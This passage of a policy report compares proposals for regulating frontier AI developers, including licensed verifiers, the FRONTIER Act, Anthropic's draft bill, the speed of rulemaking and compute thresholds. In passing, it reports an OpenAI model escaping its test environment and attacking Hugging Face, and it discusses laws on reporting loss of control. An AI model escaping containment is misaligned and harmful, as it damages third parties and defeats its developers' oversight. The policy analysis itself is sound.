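3. The verifier audits the developer every year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. Nobody can then sue the developer in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
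5. The commission audits the verifiers and can revoke the licence of a negligent one.

The commission would have no broad power to make rules. Ball wants several verifiers so that they can try different methods, keep costs down and perhaps specialise, for example in models whose weights anyone can download.

Developers may flock to the most lenient verifier. Ball would deter this by making them share the consequences. Suppose two companies hire the same lax verifier, and criminals use one company's model in a major cyberattack. If the commission revokes the verifier's licence, both companies lose their protection from lawsuits, so the careful company has a reason to avoid that verifier. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. A commission may be unwilling to revoke the licence of a verifier that has certified half the industry.

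Protection from lawsuits is also a poor incentive to prevent accidents like those of 2026. Ball's proposal would protect developers when others misuse a model, but leave them liable when a model escapes from their own test environment. So a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from claims over the attack on Hugging Face. A verifier's standards could still cover escapes, but a developer worried mainly about escapes would gain little by joining.

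### A duty of openness

A government could also require openness without requiring independent verification. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal law of this kind. It would require companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years to publish a safety framework. Each company would decide the specifics, but its framework would have to state which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it uses and when it would stop training or release.

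The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, would enforce the law. It could make rules on matters such as disclosure formats and what counts as a substantial change to a model. For three years, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health.

Ball's draft requires less than California's SB 53, which obliges a company to comply with its own framework. The draft requires a company to publish a framework but doesn't expressly require it to follow that framework. The FTC might be able to treat a failure to do so as deception, but it would have to show that the failure was deceptive.

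The draft is also hard to reconcile with Ball's paper. The draft declares tort law better suited to AI than "static regulations or licensure", while Ball's paper warns that relying on tort would let judges and juries with no expertise write the first standards, and proposes licensing verifiers instead. The draft does allow for verifiers, since it requires a developer to explain when and how it will use them.

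### Fathom's case for testing the models

Fathom argues that government cannot keep up with the technology and that nobody should trust companies to grade their own work. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* therefore proposes that government decide how safe a model must be, the company build it, and a licensed verifier test whether it meets that standard.

Fathom's verifier would examine the models with its own tools. If a company promised a week of testing and did it, an auditor under the Illinois law would pass the company, but Fathom's verifier could find that a week was too little.

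Fathom used to describe verification as a voluntary scheme in which companies would seek a "gold standard" seal of approval. It now thinks participation should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. That change is sensible, because the company that most needs checking can stay out of a voluntary scheme.

States have started with voluntary verification. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has ordered a study. California's SB 813, which would have offered a shield from tort liability, failed this session.

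### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
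| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it; register with the Department of Commerce |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety work continuously |

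The FRONTIER Act's lower two tiers resemble the state laws, but they usefully require a developer to report losing control of a model even if no one dies or is injured. The state laws require a report in that case only if the event fits another category. The Act does not define "loss of control", but OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably count.

The verifier judges whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $200 billion and sees a 1% chance that it causes a disaster costing $10 trillion. On a simple calculation, the expected cost is $100 billion, so the model passes. A verifier who put the chance at 3% would fail it, and nobody can measure the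 chance precisely enough to tell which verifier is right.

Congress would at least decide that benefits can justify some risk of catastrophe, which is more than the EU's legislators decided in the AI Act. But a private firm would weigh those benefits against the risk, and supporters of detailed statutes want elected legislators to answer for such judgments.

No section of the bill plainly requires a very large developer to reach the acceptable level or to make the repairs that its verifier recommends, although Fathom praises the bill for holding companies accountable to this standard. The developer must hire a verifier, give it access, respond to its report within 14 days and publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million a day for each failure to do these things. Commerce might be able to add a duty to meet the level or make the repairs, since its rules on verification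 must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase may refer only to verifiers.

If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. For a serious problem that is not yet an emergency, the government can order another assessment but has no clear power to order a repair. Fathom has also noticed this gap and wants the government to have tools to get such problems fixed early.

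A would-be verifier applies for a licence by submitting a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The plan describes its tests and methods, how it will follow up on defects and keep its methods current, and its staff's qualifications. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

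The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example:

- the plan is materially misleading;
- the verifier departs from the plan in a way that impairs its work;
- the verifier loses its independence;
- new technology makes its methods obsolete;
- models that it verified fall short of the acceptable level.

A verifier can avoid the last of these by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. Verifiers therefore have a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

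**What Commerce may set by rule.** The bill's rulemaking power looks fairly broad, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls it "narrow". Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, covering at least nine subjects, including risk thresholds and the security of model weights. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments and review the rules on frameworks every year. The Under Secretary could presumably require every framework to include a particular kind of test. The bill therefore mixes private verification with ordinary regulation, and how much detail it leaves to private firms would depend on who held the post.

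The Under Secretary can also raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but cannot lower them. If better methods let a company use only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model as dangerous as those the act covers, the company would fall outside the act until Congress amended it.

The duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for clients. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. Canada's bill had the same weakness. Large developers would still have to publish and follow a framework in the meantime, because that duty has its own start date.

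In return, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal act, and states would keep their general laws, so California could probably still bring a case like its suit against OpenAI.

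LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have been working on a rival bill, which Semafor describes as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The bill would regulate Anthropic, among other companies. Anthropic also had a recent reason to care who can halt a model, because in June the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

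According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. It would also override some state laws. The draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in its provisions on outside evaluators and the power to halt a model, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes.

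| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them | They register with Commerce |
| Urgent warning to Commerce | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours of completing an assessment that finds an imminent risk |
| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce; the developer can challenge the order afterwards | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request |
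| Level of harm at stake | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |

Anthropic's draft covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. The blogger thezvi quotes the comparison at length in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways. He said the draft's rulemaking power is "almost nonexistent" and its emergency power to shut down a model is weaker. He allowed that someone who takes safety seriously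 might still limit both powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked.

Bullock thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information and on keeping them employed continuously. The second advantage may be small, since the Act also requires "ongoing assessment". His last criticism was that evaluators would not need a licence. He called licensing the bare minimum for preventing a race to the bottom.

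Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety laws, criticized the draft much more harshly. In Calvin's reading, Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also limit state courts' power to halt a model. Calvin concluded that passing it would leave people less protected than they are now.

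Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics, and thezvi reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. Cimino also agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold of harm, which Anthropic took from California's law, and promised to revise the wording on state law.

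The FRONTIER Act has the same threshold, so the threshold is no reason to prefer it. The choice between a judge and a minister matters more. A judge protects a company from a vindictive official but adds some delay when a model may already be spreading. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first but limits the initial order to 45 days, which seems a better compromise for an emergency.

### Broken commitments

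Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, objects that developers have retreated from their own commitments, so government must set the standards.

Two developers have made their own safety commitments more conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that include announcing the change publicly. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in the version it adopted in February 2026 that promise is no longer unconditional.

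Anthropic's position on legislation has also changed. In June 2026 it published a framework for a federal law covering four kinds of risk, including AI that speeds up AI development, according to Quartz (2026). The October draft leaves that risk out of those for which a judge could halt a model. Anthropic also supported licensing evaluators in the June framework, according to Fathom, while the draft provides only for registering them. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that in June Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless the federal regime matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework.

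Cimino answered that the draft does not include everything the company wants and goes further in places. For example, a judge could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. The lobbying position is weaker evidence than the changes to the safety frameworks because it is not a safety commitment.

A change to a framework can also be an improvement, or a reasonable response to new evidence. If the law treated every relaxation as a breach, companies would promise less to begin with.

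The objection is strongest against laws that require only transparency. Under Ball's draft statute, a company could weaken its framework, publish the new version and still comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new version would have to meet Commerce's minimum requirements, and a verifier would tell the government if it was inadequate. However, the Act does not require the company to make the recommended repairs, and this is a serious omission because the company could refuse to make them.

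Government standards can be withdrawn too, as President Biden's order on AI was. Companies have broken promises, but that does not mean officials know how to write a good test for dangerous capabilities. The broken promises are a good argument for a government minimum that companies cannot lower on their own. Fathom already accepts most of that, since it wants government to decide what is safe enough and leave the methods to verifiers.

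### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the firms that judge them. Very few companies would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so a verifier might depend on two or three clients. If a verifier fails a company's model and costs it two months of sales, the company can hire someone else the next year, and every other verifier will notice.

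The bill has some protections against this. The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress it. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, and can revoke the verifier's licence. But because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could approve unsafe models for years before anything went wrong, and until then its record would look as good as a strict verifier's.

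The FRONTIER Act also lacks Ball's safeguard, under which a developer loses its own protection from lawsuits if its verifier loses its licence. The Act gives developers no such protection, so they have less to lose by choosing a poor verifier. It protects the verifiers instead. If a model that a licensed verifier assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier would risk its licence but would not have to compensate anyone.

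AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also stands to lose money. That would improve incentives if insurers were willing to sell the cover. According to Ball's paper, uncertainty about liability in the 1980s made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for makers of vaccines and aircraft, among others. Insurers would find the risks of frontier AI harder to price than those of vaccines or aircraft.

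A simpler remedy would be for Commerce to assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose them, with companies paying into a common fund. Anthropic's June framework supported pooled funding, and Cimino has said that the company is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". Assignment would remove most of the verifiers' incentive to be lenient, but also the competition for clients that Ball expected to keep costs down. It would also give the government a larger role than Ball wanted.

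## Whether regulations and codes can be changed faster than statutes

Supporters of delegation give speed as a reason more often than any other. Keir Starmer cited it when his government wanted power to rewrite the Online Safety Act, and Baroness Evans did so in defence of framework acts. Officials can skip the stages that a bill goes through, but they have their own procedures, which often take years.

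### American regulations

The best measurements come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Of its reports, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) shows the largest gap between how quickly regulations can be changed in theory and how long they take in practice. It covers the 58 significant rules that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA calls these rules "standards", but they bind employers as other regulations do. OSHA took an average of 7 years and 9 months to finish one, counting from its first public notice that work had begun. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

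OSHA is unusually slow. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 important rules, picked at random from four agencies, and found that they took about 4 years on average, with a range from about 1 year to nearly 14. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. Towns (2009), a letter from the congressman who had requested the study, gives averages of about 1 year for the Securities and Exchange Commission, 5½ for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 7 for the Food and Drug Administration, though each figure is based on only four rules.

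Aviation rulemaking is somewhere in between. GAO studied 76 significant rules that the Federal Aviation Administration worked on between 1995 and 2000, according to AIN's trade news report *GAO* (2007). The agency generally took about two and a half years per rule, but six rules took ten years or more. It reformed its procedures in 1998 to speed up rulemaking, but median times increased over the next three years.

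Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by a consumer group that wants more regulation, finds that economically significant rules took an average of 2.4 years to complete, rising to 3.4 years for those finished in 2015. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* finds a median of only 13 months and argues that delay is a problem at particular agencies. The results conflict less than they appear to, because a few very slow rules raise an average without moving the median much, and Cato's sample includes some rules that agencies made final at once. Cato agrees that OSHA is slow, as the agency's four rules in its sample took a decade on average.

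People usually time a bill from its introduction, when it has already been drafted. The fairer comparison for OSHA is therefore the time from published proposal to final rule, which averaged 3 years and 3 months.

These times are mostly for new rules or major revisions. OSHA's record is also discouraging for smaller changes, such as changing one number in an existing rule, which should be quicker. In its first two years, OSHA could adopt existing industry standards without the usual procedure, and hundreds of its requirements still draw on about 200 of them. By 2012, the vast majority had not changed since OSHA adopted them, although it had the power to revise them throughout.

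OSHA can sometimes act quickly without writing a rule, because its statute contains a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. In 2009, after holiday crowds crushed a worker to death, it used that duty against a large retailer without waiting for a regulation on crowds. A broad duty in an AI statute could cover a new danger in the same way, but companies would be less sure what it required of them.

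### British regulations and EU delegated acts

The parliamentary stage for British regulations is short. Under the negative procedure, a minister normally lays them before Parliament at least 21 days before they take effect, and either House has 40 days to object. Preparing them takes much longer. The Robens committee reported an average of five years from first draft to final text, but that figure is half a century old and a weak guide to how fast a department could work today. More recently, the Online Safety Act left a lot to regulations and codes, and the full regime will have taken about three and a half years to put in place.

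Before the Commission adopts a delegated act under the EU's AI Act, it must consult experts from the member states. After adoption, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives some idea of how long legislators expect the process to take. It instructs the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on products whose own safety laws already offer equal protection. Including the normal objection period, the process would take about 15 months. This deadline applies to only one set of acts, and the Commission may miss it.

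### How fast legislatures have acted on AI

Legislatures have been quicker than their reputation.

| Statute | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Publication, July 2024 | 39 months |
| Amendment of the AI Act | Commission proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced, January 2025 | Signed, September 2025 | 9 months |
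| Replacement text for New York's RAISE Act | Original act signed, December 2025 | Amendments signed, March 2026 | 3 months |
| Illinois's act | Senate revived a dormant bill, May 2026 | Signed, July 2026 | 2 months |
| British ministers' power over AI chatbots | Government added a clause to a bill, March 2026 | Law, end of April 2026 | 2 months |

All of these except the original AI Act took less time than the average for any American agency that GAO studied, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. But in the fastest cases, some of the work had already been done. New York and Illinois borrowed most of their text from California, and the British clause was added to a bill that was nearly through Parliament.

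The table also leaves out the failures. Canada's bill died after two and a half years. Britain's AI bill, promised in 2024, has never appeared, and Congress has passed no law on frontier AI at all. The American averages have the same defect, since they omit rules that an agency never finished. (When GAO reported in 2012, OSHA had been working on a rule about silica dust since 1997.)

A legislature that wants to change an AI law can do so in a few months, but it may not take up the change, because a bill has to compete for time with every other bill. A minister who already has the power to make regulations can start on any working day. Not having to wait for legislative time is a better argument for delegation than the difference in how long the two procedures take.

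### Europe's late standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems show what happens when a statute depends on detail that somebody else must write. These rules cover systems such as those that sort job applicants, assess people for credit or form part of medical devices. They are separate from the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, among other things. It leaves the technical content to harmonised standards. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, to write the standards.

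The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) records that the two standards bodies were reporting "significant delays" by September 2024. In April 2025 they told Euronews that the work, then due that August, would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025). In June the Commission replaced its original request with a new one covering ten subjects. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, although the bodies had already said they would probably miss it.

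The blogger adamleonsmith says the number and complexity of the standards slowed the standards bodies down, as did their limited resources and requirements in the Act that no existing international standard covered. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards, and it had to reach consensus.

In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if its public consultation went well, and to save any comments for the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. They also set up a smaller group to finish the drafts that were furthest behind. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

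The first standard, on how a company should organise its quality management, was ready on 12 July 2026 but did not yet have legal effect. The Commission must first check that a standard matches the Act and then publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission published the reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard took almost 41 months from the first request to legal effect, compared with 39 months for the Act from proposal to publication.

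The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver, and a spokesperson had told Euronews (2025) that it might consider temporary alternatives. These were also late, and so was the official guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published that guidance only in draft, on 19 May 2026, less than 11 weeks before the duties were to apply (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*).

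The legislature therefore changed the statute. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, the European Parliament adopted its first set of amendments in March 2026, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have begun. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

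The amending law lists three reasons for the delay: late standards, late guidance and the late appointment of national authorities to enforce the rules. Better standards alone might not have prevented it. The rules could legally have taken effect without the standards, since a company could have worked out its own way to comply and defended it, but Parliament and the Council thought this would cost too much.

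The delay is good evidence that technical standards are slow to write, because committees of industry and national representatives write them by consensus. It is weaker evidence that regulations are slow, because ministers and agencies do not need consensus. A code can also be much quicker. The experts who drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models finished in about ten months, and the amendment did not change the start date of those models' duties, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out.

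The episode also shows a drawback of putting dates in a statute, since the Commission could not postpone the duties by itself. It proposed that the duties begin some months after it decided that the standards and guidance were ready, or on the two later dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around and the Commission cannot quietly put off. But if the remaining standards are late again, the legislature will have to pass another amendment or let the duties start without them.

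An amendment that postpones duties is easy to pass when much of industry wants it, but the same law also added a new prohibition. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the system's supplier intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. British ministers faced a very similar problem after the Grok scandal and took a power to make regulations later, while the EU put the prohibition itself into the statute within the eight months.

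### A compute threshold after two years

The compute threshold is supposed to be the best example of a detail that goes out of date too quickly to put in a statute. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP because it believes that models trained with that much compute can give dangerous help with a biological weapon. Suppose also that better training methods cut the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year. After one year a developer needs only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to produce an equally dangerous model, and after two years only 1.1 × 10^25, so the law covers neither model.

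Nobody knows the exact rate, and the result is sensitive to it. If the rate is twofold a year, the developer needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. If it is fivefold, the developer needs only 4 × 10^24. Some methods add almost nothing to the compute count. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which passes on many of the larger model's abilities with little computation. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation among the developments that undermine compute thresholds.

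The times above can also be applied to the example, assuming that officials start correcting the figure today and the requirement keeps falling by a factor of three each year.

| Time needed to change the figure | Fall in the computation needed by then |
|---|---|
| 8 months (the EU's amendment of the AI Act) | About 2-fold |
| 15 months (the timetable for the EU's new delegated acts) | About 4-fold |
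| 7 years and 9 months (OSHA's average) | About 5,000-fold |

None of these procedures can keep a single numerical threshold accurate, so whoever sets it has to leave a margin or add another way to cover capable models that fall below it.

A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad over time. As companies buy more chips, more of them cross it, including companies well behind the frontier. This is the complaint in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to spare local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supports revising the figure and letting developers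 rebut the presumption that their model is risky.

The computation threshold has to fall over time if the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, and rise if it is meant to cover only the few leading developers. Engineers can measure how much computation a given ability requires, but they can't say which purpose the law serves. If a legislature let officials set the threshold without stating the law's purpose, it would also be letting them decide who has to obey the law.

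### Who may move the line

The EU, California and South Korea have given three different answers.

| | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Where it is | The AI Act | SB 53 | Rules under the AI Basic Act |
| Who can change it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, with yearly advice from officials | The government |
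| Can the law reach a capable model below the line? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No | No |

The last row matters because, under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can decide that a particular model has abilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most capable models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer in the example who needed only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold anyway. If a later developer needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could still bring that model under the Act without changing the threshold, while California would have to amend its statute.

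South Korea delegated the most and offers the best evidence here that regulations can be made quickly. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the Act gave "scant detail" on the scope of the obligations or who owes them. The Ministry of Science and ICT issued a draft decree on 8 September 2025, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025). After taking comments, the ministry decided in December to keep the draft largely unchanged and rejected calls to suspend the obligations (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The decree took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026, four and a half months after the draft was issued.

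The developer of a model above the threshold may have to plan how it will manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report on this to the ministry. Accounts differ on which document sets the threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) traces it to the ministry's announcement of the decree, while Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* places it in a separate draft notice on safety. Neither a presidential decree nor a ministry notice has to go back to the National Assembly, but the notice would be easier to change because it does not have to go through the cabinet, as a decree does.

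Two features weaken the Korean threshold. A model must meet both the computation figure and other criteria, including representing the state of the art (ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*), so a model below 10^26 FLOP is outside these duties however capable it is. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it investigates or imposes fines (Yoo, 2026), so although officials wrote the rules on time, nobody will face a penalty under them until 2027 at the earliest.

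### Powers that officials have not used

A power to update the law quickly helps only if somebody uses it, and no delegated compute threshold for AI appears to have changed so far.

- **EU.** The figure was still 10^25 in the text of the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026.
- **South Korea.** The figure has applied for less than a year, so it is too early to expect a revision.
- **United States.** President Biden's order of 2023 set a line at 10^26 FLOP for reporting to the government and told the Commerce Department to update it regularly. President Trump revoked the order before the department had changed the figure.

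California has no delegated threshold, and its legislature has not changed the figure in SB 53 either.

The EU's case is the most informative, because the Commission has been under pressure to act. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief governments on a new compute threshold. When it proposed to amend the AI Act that November, the technology lobby group CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that the proposal missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold". In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, but it had set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). By April it had still not committed to changing the threshold. During this time Parliament and the Council considered and passed an amending statute.

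The Commission may have had good reasons not to raise the figure, since doing so would free some companies from safety duties and a mistake would be embarrassing in the first year of enforcement. But the Act says that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts when these are necessary to keep the thresholds up to date, though it gives no timetable for deciding whether they are.

The same amending statute removed the Commission's unused power to give a code of practice "general validity" by implementing act. The legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval.

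American experience suggests that officials move faster when a legislature sets a deadline. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA rules that GAO studied. Those nine took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. Congress had also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps, so the deadlines were not the only cause. EPA officials told GAO that the Clean Air Act helps them by requiring regular reviews of certain pollution limits. OSHA's statute requires no such reviews. It includes an emergency power, but as of 2012 OSHA had not used it since 1983 because the evidence the statute requires was too hard to assemble.

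Financial rules can also specify what will trigger their own review. In July 2026 the European Commission adopted a delegated act that sets new clearing thresholds for derivatives and the triggers for the next review of those thresholds, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending RTS on clearing thresholds under EMIR* (2026). A firm whose positions exceed a threshold must put its trades through a clearing house. For AI, a study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular review periods for the compute threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

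California already reviews its threshold every year, but the officials who do so can only give advice. The European Commission can change its threshold but has no fixed date for reviewing it. An AI statute could combine the two approaches by stating what the threshold is for, letting a regulator change it, and requiring the regulator to publish a decision every year, with reasons if it makes no change.

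## Who controls the people who write the detail

A regulator that can move a threshold helps decide which of the world's richest companies the law applies to, even if it has to publish its reasons every year. The companies and the politicians who appoint its head will try to influence it. How well it resists depends a good deal on whether its staff know enough to disagree with the companies, and on what the courts allow.

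### What officials can find out for themselves

In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for assessing frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that NIST has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

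Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. An earlier outline allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, and it is unclear who has the resources to design the tests. It tells the federal personnel office to widen the hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists, but the government will still have to compete with developers on salary.

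The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August, while Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) still needs the companies' consent.

Access is of limited use if nobody has decided which test results should stop a release. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the US government, the British institute and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using the model.

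*From Principles to Rules* would give officials a large role in overseeing developers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when such a role is justified. Supervision here means giving officials both the power to gather information from a company and wide discretion over what to do with it, as bank supervisors have. The article would allow it only under three conditions:

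- no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim;
- the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion;
- supervision could in fact achieve the aim.

The article concludes that frontier developers meet all three conditions. The third looks the most doubtful, because a supervisor who must rely on the company's account of what a model can do will not achieve much. Supporters of private verifiers would dispute the first. The second depends on how officials behave when few people can check them, and the article acknowledges that supervisors sometimes have real power but limited accountability.

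### Lobbying over the EU's code

The 13 experts who wrote the EU's code of practice faced a lot of lobbying, though they did not have to win a vote. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. The groups found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had more access to the process, Euronews reported. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

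Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes one of the papers, a confidential one in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Another, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, is public in the German parliament's lobby register and warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

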